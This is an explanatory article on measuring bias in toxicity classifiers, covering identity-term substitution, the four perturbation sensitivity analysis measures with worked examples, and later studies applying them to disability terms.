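# Perturbation sensitivity analysis for bias in toxicity classifiers, and what averaging across sentences hides

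## Toxicity classifiers and the problem of identity terms

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely people are to find a piece of text rude or abusive. Websites use these programs to sort or remove comments when there are too many for moderators to read. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) reported in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that one classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "Some people are straight" at 0.02.

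Neither sentence is rude, and they differ only in one identity term, a word or phrase that names a social group or its members. With other terms substituted, the classifier returned 0.46 for "Muslim", 0.28 for "Jewish" and 0.04 for "Christian". These scores come from a baseline model rather than a commercial product. Garg and colleagues trained it on 160,000 Wikipedia comments for experiments on repairing the fault. Commercial products have had the same fault, and researchers have spent years working out how to measure it.

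### From score to label

To build a toxicity classifier, researchers collect comments, ask people to mark each one as toxic or non-toxic, and fit a model that predicts the marks. The number the model returns for a comment is its toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and much of the later work uses the same wording. The score is therefore a prediction of how readers will react. The model treats a comment scored 0.9 as very likely to offend, but not necessarily as nastier than one scored 0.7.

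Many uses require a yes-or-no answer, so each site picks a threshold and labels a text toxic if its score is at or above it. Researchers often use values between 0.5 and 0.7, while the Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* documents a default of 0.8, above which the plugin rejects a comment. Of the sentences above, a site would reject only "Some people are gay" at a threshold of 0.8, but would also reject "Some people are Muslim" at 0.4. At 0.5, the sentence about Muslims falls just below the threshold and gets the same label as the sentence about Christians, even though their scores differ by 0.42.

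Most studies in this field examined Perspective API, a free service from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that it processed 500 million requests a day in 2021. The New York Times and Vox Media have used it. Jigsaw will close the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

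### What the errors cost

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it labels toxic, and its false negative rate is the share of toxic texts it labels harmless. Raising the threshold for labeling a text toxic lowers the first rate and raises the second, so a site that raises it to reduce wrongful removals has to leave more abuse up.

Both rates also depend heavily on the texts, so a single error rate means very little unless we know which texts it was measured on. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services on several collections of labelled text, each half hateful and half not. On long comments from online forums, Perspective API had a false positive rate of 3.3% and a false negative rate of 20.9%. On ToxiGen, a set of largely machine-written statements in which the hate is mostly implicit, its false positive rate was only 1.2%, but its false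 negative rate was 75.4%. On HateXplain, a set of short social media posts, its false positive rate was 42.3%.

False positives mostly harm writers, whose comments are removed or delayed, and some writers stop posting. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which the wrongful removal of posts about disability led disabled people to censor themselves and withdraw from platforms. False negatives harm readers, especially members of the groups under attack, who may also leave.

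The harm a wrong score causes depends on how the site uses it. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists feedback to commenters, help for moderators and filters for readers as possible uses. Dixon and colleagues considered a model that gives high scores to any comment containing "gay". If a site deletes every comment above a threshold, people will find it hard to discuss subjects in which the word naturally comes up. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others. If the site publishes reviewed comments in batches, the model may have no unfair effect on writers. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguished "unintended bias", a property of the model, from "unfairness", a property of its use.

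### How a model learns the association

Dixon and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, traced the problem to the training data. Early versions of their classifier gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The training set held 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. A comment with the word in it was thus about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. In a test sample from the same source 9.6% of comments were toxic, which allows a rough estimate by Bayes' rule:

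P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

So more than half of the comments containing "gay" were probably abusive. Other terms were less concentrated in toxic comments. "Homosexual" was four times as frequent in toxic comments as in comments overall, "Muslim" was twice as frequent, and "heterosexual" was slightly less frequent.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the labelled examples. When most comments containing a word are toxic, the model can easily learn to reduce that error by raising the score whenever the word occurs. Distinguishing "gay" as an insult from "gay" as a description would reduce the error further. The networks that Dixon and colleagues used could make such distinctions, but the data contained so few harmless examples of the word that training barely penalised the cruder rule. Toxic comments also tended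 to be short, so a short, neutral sentence containing the word resembled the abusive examples more closely than a long one did.

Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. Nearly all the passages were harmless, and they were chosen so that comments containing the affected terms would be toxic about as often as other comments of the same length. The researchers then added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. This total fell by 29% with the balanced data, but rose by about 5% in a control model given the same number of randomly chosen passages. The comparison is good evidence that the imbalance was a cause, though it may not have been the only one, since most of the variation between terms remained.

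### Two ways to look for the problem

One way to find identity-term bias is to sort a large set of labelled comments by the group they mention and compare the classifier's error rates across groups. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, did this with a newly trained classifier that was wrong on only 5.35% of test comments at a threshold of 0.5. Its error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments that mentioned white people than on comments that mentioned no group. The gap was 16.5 points for gay and lesbian people and 3.8 points for Christians.

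Such figures matter because they describe what happens to real comments. They are weaker evidence of a word's effect because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, they rest on two assumptions.

The labels have to be right, because a model that copies annotators who were too quick to call a group's speech toxic will show no errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

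The comments about each group also have to be comparable, and they rarely are. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had people label 1.8 million online comments and found that 8% were toxic. The share was 28% among comments that mentioned homosexual people, 21% among those that mentioned transgender people, and 15% among those that mentioned men. Borkan and colleagues designed measures that unequal shares of toxic comments do not distort, but the harmless comments can differ too. Suppose group names have no effect on a classifier's output, but it wrongly flags quoted insults as toxic. If people who write about gay people often quote an insult in order to object to it, and people who write about Christians seldom do, the false positive rate will be higher for comments about gay people. The comparison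 would then suggest that the classifier is biased against the word "gay" when it is not. Surana's result for white people is open to the same doubt, since the word "white" may affect it less than the arguments about race in which the word tends to appear.

The other way is to change only the identity term in a sentence and compare the two scores. Because the other words are identical, any difference in score comes from the term. This also requires no toxicity labels, because "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" should score about the same, whatever the right score is. Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 cannot both be correct. Perturbation sensitivity analysis, published in 2019, defines a set of measures based on this kind of substitution.

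Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, show that comparing error rates over a whole test suite can give very different results from comparing them on identical sentences. They asked four large language models to pick out hate speech in HateCheck, a published test suite that includes 421 sentences in versions for seven groups. Over the whole suite, one of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Much of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility and which the suite contains for only some groups. Another model, Hy4 Preview, still missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage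 points more often than the same statements about other groups. Wang and Song needed labels to count these misses as errors, because substituting one group for another shows only whether two scores differ. Deciding which score is wrong requires a judgement about the sentence.

Group comparison is still needed alongside substitution. Garg and colleagues note that a classifier can pass either test and fail the other. It might correctly classify every comment people write about two groups but misclassify some once the terms are swapped. It might also give identical scores after every swap but be wrong about subjects that come up mainly with one group. Some biases also have no single word to replace. Dialect, for example, runs through a whole sentence, and the 2026 review cites an earlier study by Sap and colleagues in which models were up to two times more likely to label tweets in African American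 English as offensive.

### Sensitivity that is wanted and sensitivity that is not

Dixon and colleagues point out that every model has some bias by design, and a toxicity model is meant to give toxic comments high scores. In the sentence "I met some gay people yesterday", replacing "gay people" with "straight people" should not change the score. Replacing it with a slur should raise the score, and a classifier that failed to do this would be useless to the people the slur targets. If both substitutions changed the score by 0.3, the first change would be a fault and the second would be correct. The size of the change can't distinguish the two cases, so whoever runs the test has to decide in advance which terms should make a difference.

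The decision is easy for a neutral group name in a neutral sentence, but harder when the sentence changes what the term conveys. Garg and colleagues call two texts an asymmetric counterfactual if they differ only in the identity term but should receive different scores. Their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People use the first as an insult but hardly ever the second, so a higher score for the first is defensible. A classifier forced to score both the same would either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark.

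The right score for a post containing a slur also depends on how the slur is used. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested Perspective API and eight newer systems, of the kind platforms are now adopting in its place, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Annotators from the communities concerned had judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses. The newer systems' agreement with those annotators ranged from slightly below chance to weak (between −0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and Perspective API was among the poorer performers at recognising reclaimed use. WildGuard, a model built to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. A slur should sharply raise the score of a hostile post but not of a friendly one, and the classifier often has only the text to distinguish them. Dixon and colleagues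 included "queer" in their list of common identity terms, but some people still use it as an insult, so a word like this has no single correct effect on the score.

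## How perturbation sensitivity analysis works

*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) tests classifiers by swapping the names of people in sentences, assuming that the name should not change the score. One toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90, "I hate Katy Perry" at 0.80, "I hate Taylor Swift" at 0.74 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. A site that blocked anything scoring above 0.7 would let through only the sentence about Rihanna, although all four express the same hostility.

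The main experiments used the names of controversial public figures. The researchers did not test identity terms such as "Muslim" or "gay", so their results describe how two models responded to the names of famous people. Other researchers later applied the method to groups.

As with identity terms, the suspected cause is that the model learns to associate a name with the angry comments in which it appears, an association that would then extend to anyone else with that name. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) found signs of this in language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. Given only the name "Donald", the model GPT2-XL assigned a 71% probability to "Trump" as the next word. When it completed the phrase "Donald is a" 50 times, a sentiment classifier gave the results an average negative sentiment score of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for the average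 name.

### Building the test sentences

The method requires a classifier, a set of sentences X and a set of names N. The sentences should come from the kind of text the classifier will score.

Each sentence must contain a word that refers to a person. The tester picks one such word as the anchor and scores the original sentence to get the baseline score, f(x). The tester then replaces only the anchor with each name in turn and scores each new sentence. Each replacement is a perturbation. If f(x_n) is the score with name n inserted, the shift is f(x_n) − f(x).

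With |X| sentences and |N| names, there are |X| × |N| altered sentences to score. Fifty names in 1,000 sentences would require 50,000 scores, plus 1,000 baseline scores. The tester needs only the model's scores, so the method works on a commercial service as well as on a model the tester has trained.

An anchor can be a pronoun or a name, but Prabhakaran and colleagues used only third-person singular pronouns, such as "he" and "her". If they had searched for comments that already mentioned people on a list, the choice of names would have influenced which sentences entered the test, because comments about a particular person tend to reflect that person's culture and background. Pronouns avoid this because people use them for anybody. Pronouns are also common, and most languages have few enough to list easily, which makes it easier to test models in other languages. Japanese and Malay are exceptions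 because their pronouns do not form a small fixed set. The researchers balanced female and male pronouns in their sample and left the treatment of non-binary genders to later work.

Replacing only one pronoun can leave others that no longer fit. If a man's name replaces "she" in "She forgot her keys", "her" appears to refer to someone else. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) ran a similar test on large language models. They avoided the problem by writing a male and a female version of every sentence.

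### Four measures and a worked example

The scores form a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each name. Prabhakaran and colleagues defined four measures to summarise it. The example below uses invented names and scores.

| Sentence | With the pronoun (baseline) | Adler | Brandt | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I met him at the airport." | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| "Nobody believes a word he says." | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
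| "He is a pathetic liar." | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Perturbation score sensitivity, or ScoreSens, is the mean shift for one name over all the sentences:

ScoreSens(n) = mean over x in X of [f(x_n) − f(x)]

ScoreSens averages the shifts in a name's column. Adler's shifts are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03, so the ScoreSens for Adler is 0.06. It is 0.02 for Brandt and −0.02 for Cole. A positive value means that the name raises scores on average. ScoreSens is the only one of the four measures that gives a separate result for each name.

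Perturbation score deviation, or ScoreDev, measures how widely the scores for different names spread within a sentence:

ScoreDev = mean over x in X of [standard deviation over n in N of f(x_n)]

To calculate ScoreDev, first find the standard deviation of the scores in each row, then average the results. The scores in the top row are 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The other rows have standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.03, so ScoreDev is 0.04. These figures use the standard deviation formula that divides by one less than the number of names. Dividing by the number of names would give a ScoreDev of 0.033. The 2019 definition does not specify which formula to use, but the results are almost equal when the list of names is long.

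Perturbation score range, or ScoreRange, runs in the same direction but uses only the highest and lowest scores in each row:

ScoreRange = mean over x in X of [max over n in N of f(x_n) − min over n in N of f(x_n)]

The ranges are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.06, so ScoreRange is 0.08. This equals the gap between the ScoreSens values for Adler (0.06) and Cole (−0.02) because Adler has the highest score in every row and Cole the lowest. If different names had the extreme scores in different rows, ScoreRange would be larger than the gap. Adding names to the list can widen a row's range but never narrow it, so ScoreRange values from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

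Perturbation label distance, or LabelDist, uses labels instead of scores and therefore depends on a threshold, c. For each name, it compares the set of sentences labelled toxic before the replacement with the set labelled toxic afterwards:

LabelDist = mean over n in N of Jaccard({x : f(x) ≥ c}, {x : f(x_n) ≥ c})

Jaccard(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here |A ∩ B| is the number of sentences in both sets, and |A ∪ B| is the number in at least one of them. At a threshold of 0.5, only "He is a pathetic liar" is labeled toxic with the pronoun in place. With Adler's name inserted, the sentence about not believing a word is also labeled toxic. The sets share one sentence out of two, so the Jaccard distance for Adler is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Brandt and Cole change no labels, so their distances are 0. LabelDist is the average across the three names, 0.17.

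ScoreSens and LabelDist compare each name with the pronoun it replaced, while ScoreDev and ScoreRange compare the names only with one another. If the model added another 0.05 whenever any name replaced a pronoun, every ScoreSens in the example would rise by 0.05. LabelDist at 0.5 would double to 0.33, because Brandt's name would push the middle sentence over the threshold too. ScoreDev and ScoreRange would not change. A model that treats all names alike can therefore have a high LabelDist if it treats names differently from pronouns. A tester can compare two names by subtracting one ScoreSens from the other, which cancels out the pronoun's score. In the example, Adler's name scores 0.04 higher than Brandt's on average.

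In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) classified measures from 146 papers on bias in language technology by what each measure compares. They class ScoreSens as a measure that compares each group with a background, here the unaltered sentence. ScoreDev and ScoreRange compare all the groups at once. They consider such measures useful for a first look, but further inspection is needed to determine the nature of any bias. LabelDist was one of four measures that did not fit their scheme. They also note that the 2019 definitions do not mention protected groups, the groups that discrimination law covers. Male and female names belong to a single set, so ScoreDev and ScoreRange would not distinguish a model that scores all women's names higher from one that scores an arbitrary half of the names higher.

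### The 2019 experiments

Prabhakaran and colleagues took their sentences from RtGender, a collection of more than 25 million online comments that Voigt, Jurgens and colleagues had published in 2018 to study how people respond to women and men. They used four of its five parts:

- replies to Facebook posts by members of the US Congress;
- replies to Facebook posts by 105 other public figures, including journalists, actors, novelists and athletes;
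- replies to comments on Reddit, a discussion site;
- replies to posts on Fitocracy, a site where people log and discuss their exercise.

They drew 1,000 random comments from each part, all at most 50 words long and containing a third-person singular pronoun. They chose the names of controversial people, judged by how often editors changed their Wikipedia pages, because they expected such names to carry strong associations. This choice suited a demonstration, but it means the results probably overstate how much a typical name matters.

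They tested one toxicity model, with scores from 0 to 1, and one sentiment model, with scores from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). They did not name either, so readers cannot connect the results to a particular product.

| Source of comments | ScoreRange, toxicity | ScoreRange, sentiment | ScoreDev, toxicity | ScoreDev, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures' Facebook pages | 0.118 | 0.420 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
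| Politicians' Facebook pages | 0.107 | 0.360 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| Reddit | 0.107 | 0.376 | 0.022 | 0.072 |
| Fitocracy | 0.103 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.071 |

In an average comment, changing the name could move the toxicity score by a little over a tenth of the scale. ScoreRange was nearly five times as large as ScoreDev, which shows how far the highest- and lowest-scoring names in a sentence were from the rest.

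Prabhakaran and colleagues concluded that the sentiment model was much more sensitive to names than the toxicity model. Part of the difference comes from the sentiment model's scale, which is twice as long. After the sentiment figures are halved, its ScoreRange is still 1.7 to 1.8 times that of the toxicity model, so the conclusion holds, but the gap is smaller than it appears in the table. They also described the values for comments on public figures as much larger than the others, but the differences are modest. The toxicity ScoreRange was 0.118 for these comments and between 0.103 and 0.107 elsewhere.

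A plot of the toxicity model's ScoreSens on the Reddit comments shows the results for individual names, which are disguised because of their sensitive nature. Some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average, while others lowered it by almost 0.02. Politicians and actors tended to have higher values than musicians and athletes.

Chance is unlikely to explain the largest of these averages. Even if the shifts for a name had a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their mean over 1,000 comments would be about 0.003, a tenth of the largest averages.

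The gap between the highest and lowest name averages on Reddit was roughly 0.05, about half the ScoreRange of 0.107 for the same comments. The two figures would have been equal if the same two names had been at the extremes in every comment, as Adler and Cole are in the worked example, so the highest- and lowest-scoring names must have changed from comment to comment. Much of the spread came from how particular names combined with particular wordings, which a single average for each name cannot show.

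### How many labels change

A shift of 0.03 changes a label only if the baseline score is close to the threshold. To find out how often labels changed, Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated LabelDist at a series of thresholds and got values between 0.10 and 0.40. They took this to mean, roughly, that replacing a pronoun with a name could flip 10–40% of the sentences labelled toxic at a given threshold.

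That reading is correct only in a special case, because a Jaccard distance combines labels gained with labels lost. Suppose 40 of 1,000 comments are initially labeled toxic. After a name is inserted, 10 of them lose the label and 10 others gain it. Thirty comments are labeled toxic both times and 50 at least once, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 30/50 = 0.40. Yet only 25% of the comments initially labeled toxic lost the label, and only 2% of all labels (20 of 1,000) changed.

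The distance is also 0.40 if 60 comments are labeled toxic at the start and a name adds 40 more without removing any. For the distance to equal the share of toxic comments that flip, the name must remove labels and add none. A site therefore cannot use LabelDist alone to determine whether a name would cause wrongful removals or let abuse through.

The distance differs even more from the share of all sentences that flip. But in *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) inserted disability terms into sentences and interpreted distances of 0.17 and 0.47 as 17% and 47% of the sentences changing from positive to negative.

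The threshold also affects LabelDist by changing how many sentences are labeled toxic. In the worked example, Adler's name changes one label at a threshold of 0.5, and LabelDist is 0.17. At 0.8, only "He is a pathetic liar" is toxic with the pronoun, and the only change is that it is no longer labeled toxic when Cole's name replaces the pronoun. The distance for Cole is then 1, and LabelDist is 0.33. One label in nine changes at each threshold, but LabelDist doubles because fewer sentences are toxic at 0.8. At 0.9, no sentence is toxic before or after any replacement, so the formula divides zero by zero, and the tester has to decide what value to use.

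Prabhakaran and colleagues found it interesting that LabelDist remained high at high thresholds, even though names tended to move the scores of more toxic sentences less (a correlation of −0.48). This may be partly because few sentences are still labeled toxic at those thresholds, so a handful of label changes is enough to produce a large distance.

The Jaccard distance is still useful because most comments are harmless and score far below any threshold, whichever name they contain. Even if a name removed half the toxic labels, only a tiny share of all labels would change. The Jaccard distance avoids this problem by ignoring sentences labeled harmless both times. Testers can show both the direction and the scale of the effect by also reporting how many toxic labels each name adds and removes.

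### When a name should change the score

All four measures count any response to a name as a fault. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes wrong, because names carry meaning. For example, "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should have very different sentiment scores. The pair is an asymmetric counterfactual of the kind Garg and colleagues described for identity terms.

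They reply that the assumption may fail in individual sentences, but that trends over a whole corpus still indicate systematic bias. They therefore say testers should make sure the corpus covers a wide variety of contexts.

How convincing this is depends on how many sentences change meaning with the name, and in which direction. Suppose inserting a notorious person's name makes 5% of comments more hostile, and a model rightly raises those comments' scores by 0.4. If the other scores stay the same, the ScoreSens for that name is 0.02, which is not far below the largest values on Reddit. A more varied corpus stops one type of sentence from dominating the average, but it does not cancel effects that all go in the same direction. Using controversial people's names makes this worse, because those names are the most likely to change a sentence's meaning.

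The design does offer some protection. People rarely use a third-person pronoun where a name serves as a comparison, as in "he is like him", so the sample probably contained few sentences like the Hitler example. The Fitocracy results are also evidence that legitimate differences in meaning did not cause most of the spread. Fitocracy users mostly discuss exercise, where it should seldom matter which controversial person a comment mentions. If such differences had caused most of the spread, the toxicity ScoreRange should have been much lower there than on politicians' pages. The two values were almost the same, at 0.103 and 0.107.

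Another response is to remove the sentences in which the assumption fails. Elbouanani and colleagues discarded any sentence that a new name would make false or ungrammatical, such as one containing "US President Donald Trump". They then inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news reports, and asked seven language models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person. They measured inconsistency as the entropy of a model's answers to each sentence, averaged over sentences. It is zero when the model gives the same answer for every name and rises as the answers become more evenly divided. Every model showed some inconsistency in all six languages tested.

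Human annotators had already labelled the sentences, so Elbouanani and colleagues could also check whether the models' knowledge of the politicians improved accuracy. They replaced each name with an invented one suited to a person of the same gender, birth year and country. In most cases the inconsistency fell and accuracy rose slightly. If the models had been drawing useful meaning from the real names, accuracy should have fallen. The assumption that names should not matter therefore seems sound for carefully screened sentences. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary comments, because nobody has removed those in which the name does matter.

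The assumption also affects how a developer might repair a model. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest varying the names in the training data or, for people who cannot retrain the model, scoring a sentence with many different names and using the average. Averaging would remove the difference in scores between Justin Timberlake and Rihanna, but it would give a comparison to Hitler the same score as a comparison to Gandhi. Each sentence would need one call to the model per name, which would be expensive for a site with many comments.

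For future research, they proposed using personal names to study bias by nationality, caste and religion, since names often indicate these. For India, *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022) instead swapped words that directly name regions, castes and religions.

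## Applying the method to identity terms

Two of the three researchers who introduced perturbation sensitivity analysis soon applied it to phrases referring to disabled people. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 random sentences containing "he" or "she" from the Reddit part of RtGender, replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases such as "a deaf person", and scored the results with Perspective API.

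### Different phrases for the same people

Hutchinson and colleagues sorted the phrases using writing guidelines from three American organisations: the Anti-Defamation League, the ADA National Network and SIGACCESS, a group of computing researchers who work on accessibility. They classed 22 phrases as recommended, including "a blind person" and "a wheelchair user". The other 34 ranged from "a wheelchair-bound person" to "a cripple".

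The recommended phrases raised the toxicity score by 0.007 on average, and the others raised it by 0.057. Two phrases for people without disabilities, "a person without a disability" and "a normal person", left the average score almost unchanged, so replacing a pronoun with a longer phrase does not alone explain the increase.

The averages for particular types of disability varied much more:

| Type of disability | Mean shift, recommended phrases | Mean shift, other phrases |
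|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Hearing | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Chronic illness | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Mental health | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Down's syndrome | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Cognitive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Mobility | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Cerebral palsy | −0.02 | 0.08 |

The only recommended phrase for sight, "a blind person", raised the score nearly six times as much as the average recommended phrase. It also raised the score slightly more than the discouraged phrases, such as "a sight deficient person". Some recommended phrases lowered the score, which brought the overall average closer to zero.

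Unlike the names in the 2019 experiments, some of these phrases are insults that ought to raise the score. The 0.057 average for phrases that aren't recommended therefore combines wanted and unwanted sensitivity, while the 0.007 average for recommended phrases measures unwanted sensitivity.

The two lists separate these only roughly. "A disabled person" is on the discouraged list alongside slurs, although many people prefer it. Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, point to research on both sides of the choice between "disabled people" and "people with disabilities". Hutchinson and colleagues call their division coarse and say a finer one would need advice from the communities concerned. Later researchers have sought that advice. *DisaBench* (2026), a set of tests developed with disability experts, cites a 2024 study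 in which models consistently underestimated harm compared with disabled raters.

Replacing a pronoun with a description can also change what a sentence claims. "He should not be allowed to drive" is a complaint about one man, but "A deaf person should not be allowed to drive" reads as a claim about deaf people in general. A classifier could reasonably give the second sentence a higher toxicity score, even though "a deaf person" is a recommended phrase. Names rarely cause this problem because, like pronouns, they refer to a particular person.

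The average shift can also be small when the effect in some simple sentences is large. Perspective API scored "I am a person" at 0.08, "I am a tall person" at 0.03, "I am a deaf person" at 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" at 0.62. Adding "deaf" to the first sentence raised its score by 0.36, twelve times the average shift for recommended hearing phrases in the Reddit sentences. Hutchinson and colleagues may have chosen these examples because they were striking, but people do describe themselves in sentences like these.

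The likely cause is similar to the one Dixon and colleagues found for "gay". Hutchinson and colleagues examined 4,889 online comments that mentioned mental illness and found that annotators had marked 21% of them as toxic, compared with 8% in the whole collection. When they compared equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments with and without such mentions, they found that words about homelessness, guns and drugs were much more common in the comments that mentioned mental illness. A model trained on such comments could learn to associate mental illness with those subjects as well as with toxicity.

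### Social media text and templates

Venkit and colleagues tested four sentiment tools and two toxicity models on two kinds of text. They collected posts from Twitter and from a Reddit forum on disability, then replaced "disability" or "disabled" with 20 terms in four groups:

- clinical terms, such as "hearing loss" and "depression";
- everyday terms: "autistic", "deaf", "blind", "mentally handicapped" and "physically handicapped";
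- terms for people without disabilities, such as "neurotypical";
- ordinary adjectives, such as "good" and "big".

They also wrote ten templates, which they published as the Bias Identification Test in Sentiment, or BITS. Five are neutral, such as "I have a ___ friend" and "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden". The other five include a word for an emotion or an event, as in "The dinner with my ___ sibling was wonderful". Filling in every combination gives 1,920 sentences. Of these, 420 mention no group and serve as the baseline.

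Both toxicity models come from Detoxify, a free software library. T_Original was trained on Wikipedia comments, and T_Unbiased on comments that Jigsaw released in 2019 for a contest on reducing identity bias. Researchers still use both models. For example, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) applies them to online comments with a threshold of 0.6.

| Model and measure | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Terms for people without disabilities | Ordinary adjectives |
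|---|---|---|---|---|
| T_Original, mean score on social media text | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| T_Unbiased, mean score on social media text | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| T_Original, mean shift on templates | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| T_Unbiased, mean shift on templates | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Both models reacted to the everyday terms but hardly to the clinical ones. Grammar may explain part of that difference, because the two groups of terms appear in slightly different sentences. "Deaf" fits into "I have a ___ friend", but "hearing loss" does not, so Venkit and colleagues edited the sentences by hand.

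The everyday terms had far more effect in the social media text than in the templates. With T_Original, they scored 0.41 higher than ordinary adjectives in the posts but only 0.06 higher in the templates. However, the larger gap depends on a score of 0.48, which is uncertain. In their earlier version of the study, Venkit and Wilson reported 0.30 for Twitter and 0.22 for Reddit with the same model and terms, and neither paper explains the change. Both versions had 4,201 altered posts, which in the earlier version were all made from 211 original sentences. If the later study used a similar set, its averages come from far fewer than 4,201 contexts.

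A group average can hide large differences between terms. Venkit and colleagues list the shifts for individual terms in one toxicity model, evidently T_Unbiased because the group averages match. "Mentally handicapped" raised template scores by 0.253, "autistic" by 0.115, and "deaf" and "physically handicapped" by 0.067 each, while "blind" had almost no effect (−0.001). "Mentally handicapped" alone accounts for half of the group's average of 0.10. Many style guides discourage that phrase, so some of its effect may be defensible, but the increase for "autistic" in a sentence about a neighbour's butterfly garden is much harder to defend.

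### A small mean shift and a large LabelDist

On the same templates, T_Original had a LabelDist (maximum 1) of 0.92 for the everyday terms and 0.93 for the clinical terms, yet the mean shifts were only 0.06 and 0.01. T_Unbiased had a LabelDist of 0.82 for both groups.

These figures follow the column headings in the results table, which Venkit and colleagues contradict in their text. They give the sentiment tool VADER a value of 0.47 for everyday terms, but the table lists that value under clinical terms. The headings are probably right. Another tool, TextBlob, has a value of 0.00 under clinical terms, and none of the five clinical terms changed TextBlob's average score, while all five everyday terms lowered it. For the toxicity models, it hardly matters which column is which, because the two values are almost equal.

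A small mean shift and a large LabelDist are compatible because the Jaccard distance, unlike the mean, leaves out sentences that the model labels harmless both times. In a set of sentences like "I have a deaf friend", that may be nearly all of them. Suppose a tester inserts a term into 75 sentences, about the number BITS has for each term. The model labels none of them toxic beforehand. The term raises 74 scores by 0.01 and one score from 0.45 to 0.55:

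mean shift = (74 × 0.01 + 0.10) / 75 ≈ 0.011

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels no sentences toxic before the replacement and one afterwards. The Jaccard distance between the two sets of toxic sentences is 1 − 0/1 = 1, the largest possible value, although 74 of the 75 labels stayed the same.

When so few sentences are toxic, a single label can completely change the result:

| Toxic before | Toxic after | Toxic both times | Labels changed | Jaccard distance |
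|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |

The published spread of scores suggests that few BITS sentences could have been toxic at an ordinary threshold. On an earlier version of the templates, Venkit and Wilson found that T_Original's scores had a standard deviation of 0.024 for clinical terms and 0.100 for everyday terms. For any set of scores with mean m and standard deviation s, the share at or above a higher threshold c cannot exceed a fixed limit:

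s² / (s² + (c − m)²)

Neither paper gives the mean template scores, but 0.1 is a reasonable guess for such mild sentences. At the usual threshold of 0.6, the classifier could then label at most 4% of the sentences with everyday terms as toxic, or about 14 of 375. For clinical terms the limit is 0.2%, or less than one sentence.

A handful of newly toxic sentences could therefore explain most of the 0.92 for everyday terms, but not the 0.93 for clinical terms. If no sentence containing a clinical term was toxic, each distance would be 1 or undefined, depending on whether any baseline sentence was toxic. Venkit and colleagues do not state their threshold, and they may have used a much lower one. If most scores were just below it, an increase of 0.01 could push many of them over.

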